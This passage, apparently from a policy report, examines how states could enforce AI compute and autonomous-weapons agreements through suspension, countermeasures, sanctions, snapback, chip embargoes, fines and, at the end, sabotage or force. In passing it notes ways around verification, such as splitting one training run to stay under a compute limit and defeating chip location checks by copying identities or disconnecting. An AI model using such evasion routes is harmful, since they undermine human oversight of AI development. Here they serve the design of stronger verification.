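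Suspension is supposed to be reversible, so while it lasts, the parties must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's return. A state that stopped filing chip registers could resume later, but if it trained a forbidden model, nobody could be sure that the weights had been deleted. Partial suspension would be safer. For example, the other parties could suspend the violator's right to buy chips but leave the training limit and inspections in force.

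### How the INF Treaty ended

In 2018, the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 and all other land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it did not cover missiles carried by ships or aircraft.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) traces the dispute to Russian tests that, according to press reports, began in 2008. The Obama administration raised its concerns with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department formally found that Russia had violated the treaty's ban on possessing, producing or testing intermediate-range ground-launched cruise missiles. The department did not publicly name the missile or release its evidence.

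Russia denied the violation, complained that it had received no proof, and accused the United States of three violations of its own.

| Russian accusation | American reply |
| --- | --- |
| Target missiles for testing missile defences flew to banned ranges | The treaty permits older rocket stages for research, and the targets never carried warheads |
| Armed drones meet the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | Drones are reusable and return to base, unlike missiles |
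| Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The land version lacks the software and equipment to do so |

The Congressional Research Service finds that the treaty's wording supports the American position on the launchers, but suggests that Washington might still do more to reassure Moscow. The accusation was hard to dispel because the land and sea launchers shared structural parts and differed partly in software. Inspectors of autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty.

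The United States gradually gave Russia more details, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, and in late 2017 it publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was less than 480 kilometres.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he thought Russia had disguised the programme. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for testing sea- and air-launched missiles. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Either test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A developer could use much the same trick by splitting one training run into several that each stay under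 the compute limit.

The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission for compliance disputes. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute over Russia's missile, and in the meantime Russia apparently began to deploy it. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research on an American missile and economic measures against organisations that had helped develop or make the Russian one. The administration promised to stop both if Russia complied.

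Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance.

Russia and the United States met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly, and insisted that Russia verifiably destroy it. Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but NATO governments stayed away.

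On 2 February both countries suspended the treaty. The United States also gave six months' notice under its withdrawal clause. A party could invoke that clause if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests, even if the other side had not breached the treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, five years after the American finding.

Suspension allowed the United States to develop its own missiles, and on 18 August it tested a ground-launched cruise missile. But suspension did not remove the Russian missiles, and the Congressional Research Service points out that Russia could now continue without any treaty limits. Earlier pressure had not worked either, so it is hard to say that staying in the treaty would have brought Russia back into compliance.

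The United States and Russia lost little verification when the INF Treaty ended in 2019. Its on-site inspections had ended in May 2001, seven years before the suspicious missile tests, and had covered only sites named in the treaty. The two countries did lose the commission where each could demand an explanation from the other, and the rule that made a new missile a violation. Suspending a compute agreement would do more harm to verification if inspectors had to leave data centres that were still running, because the largest could perform more than 10^24 FLOP within hours.

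### Countermeasures and unfriendly acts

To put pressure on a violator without giving up the treaty, a state can begin with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. It can limit diplomatic contacts, withdraw voluntary aid or impose some kinds of embargo. These acts need no legal justification, but whether an act qualifies depends on what the state has promised. Refusing to sell chips to a country is merely unfriendly if no agreement requires the sale, but may be unlawful if a trade treaty does.

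A refusal that would otherwise be unlawful may still be justified as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, sets out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility and the accompanying commentary. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002), but they are not a treaty. Courts often rely on them as evidence of customary law, though governments dispute some parts.

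The only permitted purpose is to make the violator stop and repair the damage. Punishment is not a lawful aim. Suppose state A has trained a forbidden model, and state B wants to freeze the deposits of A's government even though a treaty protects them. B would proceed as follows:

1. It calls on A to stop the training and make good the breach.
2. It notifies A that it has decided to freeze the deposits, and offers to negotiate.
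3. It freezes them, and releases them once A has met its obligations.

The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow an injured state to take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving notice and offering talks. For example, it could freeze the money of the state in breach, which could otherwise move it within minutes of a warning. The injured state must lift the freeze if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states.

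A countermeasure must also be proportionate. Article 51 in the UN General Assembly text requires it to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied this test in a dispute over a treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned its share of the work, but the court still held that Czechoslovakia's response, diverting most of the river for its own use, was disproportionate.

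Courts have no such experience with AI. The injury from a forbidden model might be a military advantage that nobody can yet measure, or a risk of catastrophe that governments disagree about. B may respond in a different field, but the International Law Commission considers a response more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same or a closely related obligation. Withholding chips from A would therefore be easier to defend than cutting off A's access to a shared river.

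Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. The responding state can later unfreeze deposits and resume chip deliveries, but it cannot undo the publication of trade secrets it learned through inspections. Countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights, interfere with the protection of embassies and diplomats, or involve the use of force, though separate rules apply to self-defence.

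If A turns out not to have broken the limit, B's freeze is unlawful and B is responsible for it, even if B sincerely believed its intelligence. This is a strong reason to wait for a clear breach, or to start with unfriendly acts, which remain lawful even when the accusation is wrong.

Lawyers disagree about whether states not directly injured by the breach may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission called such cases controversial and the practice "embryonic", and left the question open. Supporters argue that otherwise only the injured state could enforce shared rules, and it may be too weak to do so. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers based on their own judgement. Supporters can now cite the many governments that froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022 although Russia had not attacked them.

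This dispute may not matter much for a compute limit. Under the commission's articles, a state counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the other states to which the obligation is owed. If a forbidden training run has that effect, every other member is injured. But an unlawful drone strike has an obvious victim, and other members may have only a shared interest in seeing the rule kept.

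A treaty can also restrict countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need its authorisation before they retaliate in a trade dispute. If an AI agreement copied this rule but required consensus in a council of the United States and China, either country could block countermeasures against itself.

### When a state is responsible for a company

A private developer may well be the one that exceeds a compute limit. Under the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for an "action or omission" that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A company's conduct is not normally attributable to the state unless the government directed or controlled the training run, or later adopted it as its own.

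A government can also break the agreement by failing to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid them.

Suppose a company secretly starts a training run on 3,000 H100s, which would take about ten days to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit. On day four, another state sends the government satellite images and the building's address. If officials cut the power on day six, the run has reached about 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company has trained without approval but stayed under the limit, and the government has done what anyone could reasonably expect. If officials do nothing until day 20, the run reaches about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the government is itself in breach for failing to stop it.

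The wording of the treaty could change both results. A government that a company had deceived would be excused if its duty was only to make a reasonable effort, but not if it had promised that no such run would take place on its territory. Scher and colleagues use the weaker wording for one part of the problem, requiring parties to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters assembled from loose chips.

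Requiring governments to guarantee that their companies comply gives them a stronger motive to watch those companies, but it also exposes honest governments to countermeasures for breaches they could not have prevented. A reasonable compromise would be to require governments to make an effort to find small clusters, but to guarantee compliance at declared data centres, where officials can cut the power. If a state is not responsible for a company's breach, other states can still respond with lawful but unfriendly acts and press it to prosecute the company, but they may not take countermeasures against the state.

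### When an army uses a prohibited weapon

An army is part of the state, so the state is responsible for what its soldiers do, even when they disobey orders. Responsibility is therefore easier to establish than in the company's case, although it may be harder to prove that the weapon chose its own target.

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous weapons that target people, and one army sends a swarm of them that kills 40 civilians in an enemy town. The victims' government can demand compensation, freeze assets or suspend a trade agreement, but it cannot send a swarm against the other side's civilians. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exempts provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, in particular bans on reprisals, from its rules on suspension. The rules on countermeasures contain a similar exception.

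Under a compute limit, each government restrains itself in return for the other's restraint. But the duty to spare civilians, prisoners and the wounded exists for their benefit, and they did not order the breach and usually could not have prevented it. If one side's crime released the other from this duty, civilians on both sides would lose their protection after the first violation. Enemy soldiers who are still fighting may still be attacked, but only with lawful weapons and methods.

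It is less clear whether the victim state could respond by using the banned weapon only against soldiers. A prohibition on weapons that target people probably falls under the humanitarian exception. A duty to exchange data about armed drones probably does not, so other parties could suspend it. Negotiators can settle the doubtful cases by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, even if an enemy uses them first.

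### Whether anyone can be punished

While a state can pay compensation for a breach, only individuals can be imprisoned. Using an autonomous weapon is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. But it is a war crime to intentionally attack civilians with any weapon, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An operator who sends an autonomous swarm into a crowded market to kill the civilians there commits a war crime, just as someone who shot them with a rifle would.

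Military commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch and others argue that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. Suppose a drone mistakes a group of farmers for soldiers. The drone has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime. The operator meant to hit soldiers, and the programmer never saw the farmers. Command responsibility does not obviously close this gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine is not legally a subordinate.

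Defenders of the existing law reply that people still decide to build, buy and launch the weapon. A commander who releases it among civilians without knowing what it will attack may be guilty because of that decision. Some judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a case based on recklessness might fail at the International Criminal Court.

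The gap in criminal responsibility seems real but narrower than its critics suggest. It is widest after a first, unexpected error. If the same type of drone has already attacked farmers twice and the commander has read both reports, a third launch in similar terrain is much harder to call an accident. Sealed attack records like those Altmann proposes would help prosecutors by identifying the operator and the responsible commander. States could also make it a crime to launch a prohibited autonomous weapon, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a particular death.

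### Taking the breach to the Security Council

An agreement can provide for referral to the UN Security Council, as the nuclear and chemical systems do. The Council can order measures that bind every UN member if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. After a secret training run, Council members would have to agree that the model endangered peace, which could be difficult if it had not yet harmed anyone.

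A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. A permanent member must abstain in its own dispute when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States or China could therefore veto sanctions for its own breach of a compute limit, and either could protect an ally, as Russia did for Syria.

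A Security Council veto can also block criminal trials. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court. Unless a non-member accepts its jurisdiction, the court can normally try these countries' soldiers only for crimes committed on a member's territory. The Council can refer other cases to the court, but Russia and China vetoed such a referral for Syria in 2014.

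A Security Council veto does not clear the accused state or end its duty to comply, and other governments keep all the responses described above. But a binding Council decision to impose sanctions would have overridden conflicting treaties under the UN Charter, so states could have stopped chip deliveries guaranteed by a trade agreement. Without that decision, a state that stopped deliveries would have to justify doing so itself, for instance as a countermeasure, and bear the risk of being wrong. States that traded with the violator would be free to continue.

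Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each Security Council veto, normally within ten working days. It can recommend sanctions, and no state can veto that recommendation, but it cannot require states to impose them.

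## Sanctions, chip denial and fines

A lawful response can still be too weak to have any effect. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

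Iklé developed the argument in an article the next year. As Roberts recounts, he thought the world would forget a violation too quickly for public opinion to do much damage. He expected economic and political sanctions to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and doubted that governments would keep them up once they conflicted with other policies. Restoring the military balance had a different weakness. A cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it would gain an advantage if it went undetected and be no worse off than before if it was caught. The injured state therefore had to show that it would pay for more arms and accept the risks of renewed competition.

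### How large the penalty has to be

Iklé's argument can be written as an inequality. A violation does not pay if

probability of detection × probability of a response × penalty > gain

The second probability is the chance that other states act once they have detected the violation. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of a response is 0.4, their product is 0.2, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain.

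These values are illustrative, and 0.5 may be too high for a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification regime is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part, since a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites and 80 per cent of chip diversions, but only 10 per cent of hidden data centres. The relevant probability is then 0.1, and the penalty must be more than 25 times the gain.

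The inequality applies if the violator keeps its gain even when others respond. If the response also took the gain away, the extra penalty would have to exceed four times the gain (0.2 × penalty > 0.8 × gain). Without that penalty, the violator could still expect to keep 80 per cent of the gain, which is Iklé's objection to mere restoration. For AI, it is safer to assume that the gain remains, because a violator could keep a hidden copy of a model's weights.

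The inequality also leaves out innocent parties. If a state expects rivals to accuse it whatever it does, it has less reason to comply. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, include this risk. They give an undetected violation a value of 1 to the inspected state and a false accusation a value of 0. Accepted compliance and a punished violation lie in between, at *c* and *v*. If *x* is the chance that a violator meets a response and *y* the chance that a complying state is left alone, compliance is worth *yc* on average, and cheating is worth *xv* + (1 − *x*). The state complies if

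*x*(1 − *v*) + *yc* > 1

If *c* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.3, an inspector who demands strong evidence might have *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.95. The total is then 0.90, which is below 1, so the state does better by cheating. Acting on weaker evidence might raise *x* to 0.5 but lower *y* to 0.8. The total is then 0.99, still just short of 1, because more false accusations cancel most of the benefit of catching more cheats. If better detection raised *x* to 0.5 and kept *y* at 0.95, the total would be 1.11 and the state would comply. Harsher punishment therefore does little to make up for poor evidence.

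Neither formula accounts for delay, but a leader who expects the penalty to arrive in five years, under a successor, may ignore it. Both also treat the chance of a response as fixed, although Iklé warned that a violator may "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. For past violations, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) asks whether the two sides differed in their stakes and resolve. If a government believes that a forbidden model would give it lasting dominance, there may be no realistic penalty five times as large as the gain.

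### What each measure can do

The measures available differ mainly in how soon they hurt and whom they hurt. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Speed | Main target | Cost to the sender | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Hours for an asset freeze, months or years for lost trade | An economy, or named banks and people | Lost trade, higher prices, retaliation | Easy in law, harder in politics |
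| Denying chips and chipmaking equipment | Months to years | AI developers and chipmakers | Lost sales, and stronger foreign competitors | Deliveries can resume, but lost growth stays lost |
| Cutting off cloud computing | Minutes to hours | Developers that rent chips abroad | Lost fees, harm to other users | High |
| Arms and component embargo | Weeks to years, depending on stocks | Armed forces and their suppliers | Usually small, but checking resellers is laborious | High |
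| Penalties on companies | Months to years, with appeals | The developer or exporter | Small, unless companies leave the market | A court can refund a fine |

Cutting off cloud access is the only penalty fast enough to interrupt a training run, but it doesn't affect a government that owns its data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes two measures that would disable the chips in those data centres: withdrawing the licences they need to run, and having them deactivate themselves when they pass a cap on FLOP. Both depend on hardware that states would have to install before the breach, and a state may refuse it if it distrusts whoever controls the shutdown mechanism. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

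### How often sanctions have worked

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who reviewed 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 and accepted five as successes, which lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent. He thought direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. He considered six not to be economic sanctions and three impossible to decide.

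Much of the gap comes from how success is scored. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) describes the method behind the higher figure. Researchers rate the policy outcome and the contribution of sanctions, each from 1 to 4, and multiply the two ratings. They count a product of 9 or more as a success. A partial success (3) to which sanctions made a partial contribution (3) meets this threshold exactly, even if military force contributed more.

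Elliott replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape (1998) summarises her objection and defends the original findings in the abstract of *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pape's figure is important for a government that plans to rely on sanctions alone, while the larger count is more informative for one that would combine them with other pressure.

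Newer data have not settled how often sanctions succeed. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) reports that an updated edition of the Hufbauer study, covering cases up to 2006, still found success in about a third. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, and EXEL Magazine reports that the database's creators found a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent. For the first release, *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020) found that the rate rose until 1995 and then fell. The database counts each distinct official document or media report as a case, so its rates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

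Its nine categories of objective do not include bringing a state back into an arms agreement. The average may be a poor guide to that, because success depends on the aim. According to Iacoviello, sanctions meant to defend human rights fully or partly succeed in about 40 per cent of cases, while those meant to change a specific policy or destabilise a government fail much more often. On arms control, Roberts found in 2001 that violators had rarely returned to compliance without a change of regime. But he cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea towards its 1994 deal.

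All these counts may understate the value of sanctions because they leave out threats that worked. Morgan (2025) writes in *Sanction threats* that sanctions look much more useful once researchers include threats. Suppose 100 governments consider breaking a rule. The threat of sanctions stops 70, and imposed sanctions make 10 of the other 30 back down. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 33 per cent, although the policy worked in 80 of the 100 cases. In practice, researchers can't easily tell a government that was deterred from one that never meant to cheat.

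### When sanctions are more likely to work

Demena and van Bergeijk combined 334 estimates from 37 studies and concluded that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the countries previously traded a lot and had good relations, and when the sender acts swiftly. The studies' results often conflict, even in leading journals, so these findings are only tendencies. Between the United States and China, heavy trade would favour success, but poor relations would count against it.

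Iacoviello names three conditions for sanctions to work: those imposing them must bear their own costs for long enough, the target must believe that compliance will bring relief, and the target must not find other suppliers. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted credit and arms but exempted oil, partly to protect its members' economies. Italy completed the conquest, and the League's members lifted the sanctions.

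The sanctions imposed on Russia since 2022 are the largest recent test of the third condition. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that they cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with others. American and Canadian sanctions had the strongest effects, and British and Japanese ones the weakest. The cost of trading with China, India and Turkey fell, perhaps by enough to outweigh Russia's losses. Yalcin and colleagues urge caution with these estimates, partly because war makes trade data less reliable.

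Sabatini and Isard (2025) add that governments and businesses struggle to coordinate sanctions across jurisdictions, and that officials often pursue competing goals and promise too much. Roberts noticed a related problem in arms control, where Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. An illegal drone strike in a distant war probably would not alarm every country either, though a forbidden training run might.

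### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

Sanctions pose a problem of trust for both sides. The target wants relief before it gives up anything valuable, and the government imposing sanctions fears it could not restore the pressure if the target later cheated. Yalcin and colleagues find that governments seldom lift sanctions, so targets have good reason to doubt promises of relief.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included snapback, a rule for automatically restoring lifted sanctions. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment, and UN Security Council Resolution 2231 ended six earlier sanctions resolutions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote to continue the sanctions relief; otherwise, the old sanctions returned. Since any permanent member could veto the continuation, Russia and China could not use their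 own vetoes to protect Iran.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, triggered its mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also received four. The sanctions, including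 an arms embargo and a ban on uranium enrichment, returned on the night of 27 September.

Russia and China called this void, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in 2020 and that Iran's violations were clear. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but the mechanism could not force them to apply those sanctions.

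The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran did not quickly restore compliance. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, just before Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites. That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. In November the agency's Board demanded a full account of the material, and Iran responded by ending an inspection arrangement it had made in September. The effect of snapback is hard to isolate, because American sanctions were already severe and the strikes had given Iran a new reason to keep inspectors out.

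### What an AI version would need

Snapback reimposes sanctions that were lifted earlier, but the Security Council has never imposed any over AI training. States would therefore first have to grant a benefit that they could later withdraw. Under a compute agreement, the United States could lift some of its chip controls on China and restore them after a breach. Under a weapons treaty, states could grant licences for drone components and withdraw them in the same way. Members would have to pass national laws in advance so that officials could stop deliveries without waiting for a parliament.

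The 30-day snapback period in the Iran nuclear deal would be far too long for an AI agreement. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^26 FLOP in that time, a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An AI version could freeze new chip deliveries at once and restore the remaining measures after a short review. The snapback mechanism should also last as long as the agreement, since an expiry date encourages a violator to wait for it to lapse and its opponents to rush to use it before then.

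The trigger for snapback sanctions would be the hardest part to write. If either government on a two-member council could restore sanctions alone, neither could veto sanctions against itself, but either could abandon its commitments by making a false accusation. A finding by the technical body could be the trigger instead, if both governments gave up their vetoes over that body. The agreement should also specify who loses the right to use snapback. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was not clear enough on this point to prevent the dispute of 2020.

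### Denying chips

A state may withhold chips to change a violator's mind, or simply to leave it with fewer chips. Pape calls the second approach a strategic embargo and does not count it as an economic sanction. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, judges that sanctions have generally been better at constraining targets than coercing them, though the results of constraint are harder to see.

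The American chip controls on China look more like an embargo. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and has repeatedly changed the details. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed them again a few months later. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications for such chips case by case.

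An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so a licensed shipment of 1,000 H200s would be enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. The controls therefore do not enforce a compute limit, which they were not written to do.

According to Iacoviello, there is little expectation that the restrictions on chipmaking technology will end, whatever China does. If so, they can't serve as a penalty for a later breach, because China would face them whether or not it committed one. They also give China a reason to build its own supply. To regain leverage, Washington would have to make a credible offer to ease the restrictions and be able to reimpose them after a breach.

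Chip denial also takes time to work. Suppose a violator owns a million H100-equivalents and had planned to double that number within a year. An immediate and perfect embargo would still leave it with a million, enough to pass the draft's limit in under an hour. An embargo against a state that already has many chips can restrict the next generation of models but can't stop a training run on existing hardware.

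No embargo has been perfect. Epoch AI gives a wide range for the number of chips smuggled into China, but even the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 290 times the number needed to exceed the draft's limit in a month.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, which together could exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. Trump announced the H200 sales on the same day as the case, so Chinese buyers could reasonably have wondered how long the other restrictions would last.

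Makers of chip design tools face penalties too. In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

Location checks could reveal diversion sooner. The Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 but had not become law by the end of that year, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow response proves much less, because congestion or a deliberate delay could cause it. The method also fails if someone has copied the chip's secret identity to another device, and an owner can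 avoid the test by disconnecting the chip.

### Foreign parts in drones

An embargo on drone parts has to stop goods that are much cheaper and more common than AI chips. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had identified 52 components in an Iranian Shahed-136 drone used by Russia, and that 40 of them came from 13 American companies. Iran had been under American sanctions for decades. Many of these parts are ordinary electronics that also go into cars or household appliances, and distributors may resell them several times before they reach a drone factory.

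Some of the parts support autonomy directly. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese product built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module sold for robots and cameras. Ukraine is a party to the war, and having the module does not prove that a drone chose its own target. But the find suggests that such drones need little specialized hardware that an embargo could block.

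Foreign parts found in wreckage show that some components got past the embargo, but it may still have had effects that investigators can't measure, such as drones that a factory couldn't build or money it lost to middlemen. IAI suggests that the Russian military is arguably fighting less effectively than it would without sanctions. A component embargo would therefore be more useful for limiting the size of an arsenal than for removing autonomy from it. A manufacturer can add an autonomous mode with software, and if exports of one module stopped, it would look for another.

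Serial numbers on recovered parts can lead investigators to the distributor that sold the parts. A treaty could require manufacturers to keep sales records and stop supplying any distributor whose goods repeatedly turned up in prohibited weapons. This would penalise a company that courts can reach, even when they cannot reach the army that used the weapon.

### Fines on AI companies

The EU has the clearest existing power to penalise a developer of large models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. Providers whose models were on the market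 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers duties but does not cap compute. A company may train a model with 10^26 FLOP if it meets its duties on testing, security and incident reporting, but it can be fined for hiding that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider can also try to show that its model does not carry systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

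A fine on its own may not deter much. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of a fine after detection is 0.4, as before, the expected penalty is at most €60 million, which a leading developer might pay for a few months' advantage. Losing the European market could cost it far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent. That power has less effect on a developer that uses its model only internally or sells it elsewhere.

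The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers no remedy against an autonomous weapon. Fining a private company also does not penalise a government that ordered the training run. If the state owned the company, the government would in effect be paying the fine itself.

### When the violator is the United States or China

Most sanctions in the databases were imposed by strong economies on weaker ones. An agreement built around the United States and China would have to work even if one of them broke it.

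If China were the violator, the United States could block its access to dollar payments, restrict imports from it and stop any chip sales it still allowed. The United States could also ask the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to withhold chipmaking machines, memory and processors. But China has its own chipmakers and a large stock of chips, and it can retaliate. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and drones.

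The United States and China used many of these measures against each other in 2025. After the United States raised tariffs in April, China required export licences for several rare earths, and shortages forced some carmakers to stop production. In October China announced much broader controls, partly in response to an American rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. At the end of that month, the two sides agreed to suspend the October controls and the subsidiary rule for a year. China's pressure had worked at least as well as America's. But the dispute was over trade, and neither side had to give up anything it considered decisive for its security.

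If the United States were the violator, other countries would have fewer ways to pressure it. It has most of the world's newer AI compute, so an embargo would leave it with ample hardware for years. The Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's machines and Taiwan could refuse to make American chips, but both rely on the United States for protection, especially Taiwan. China could withhold rare earths, and Europe could restrict American cloud companies, though it depends heavily on their services. A joint response would hurt the United States, but each participant would have a strong reason to wait for the others to act first.

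The most credible penalty against either country may be the one Iklé had in mind, which is that the other side stops restraining itself. Each would know that by starting a forbidden run it could restart the race and lose the safety and savings it signed the agreement to get. Neither would need a coalition or a vote to carry out the threat. But the threat is convincing only while the two are close enough for the injured side to catch up, and it won't deter a government that expects to win the race. If both governments think racing could be catastrophic, carrying out the threat would also bring about the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

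## Sabotage and military force

Two published proposals go further than resuming the race and include sabotage or military force as possible ways to stop a dangerous AI project. One is Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the American research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Neither proposal covers the use of force to stop autonomous weapons.

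### Protective actions under the draft agreement

Article XII lets any party take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military attack, against a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never joined the agreement. The party needs credible evidence that the forbidden work is under way or imminent. Its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

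As soon as security permits, the acting state must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the project has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the acting state decides that the threat is over. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

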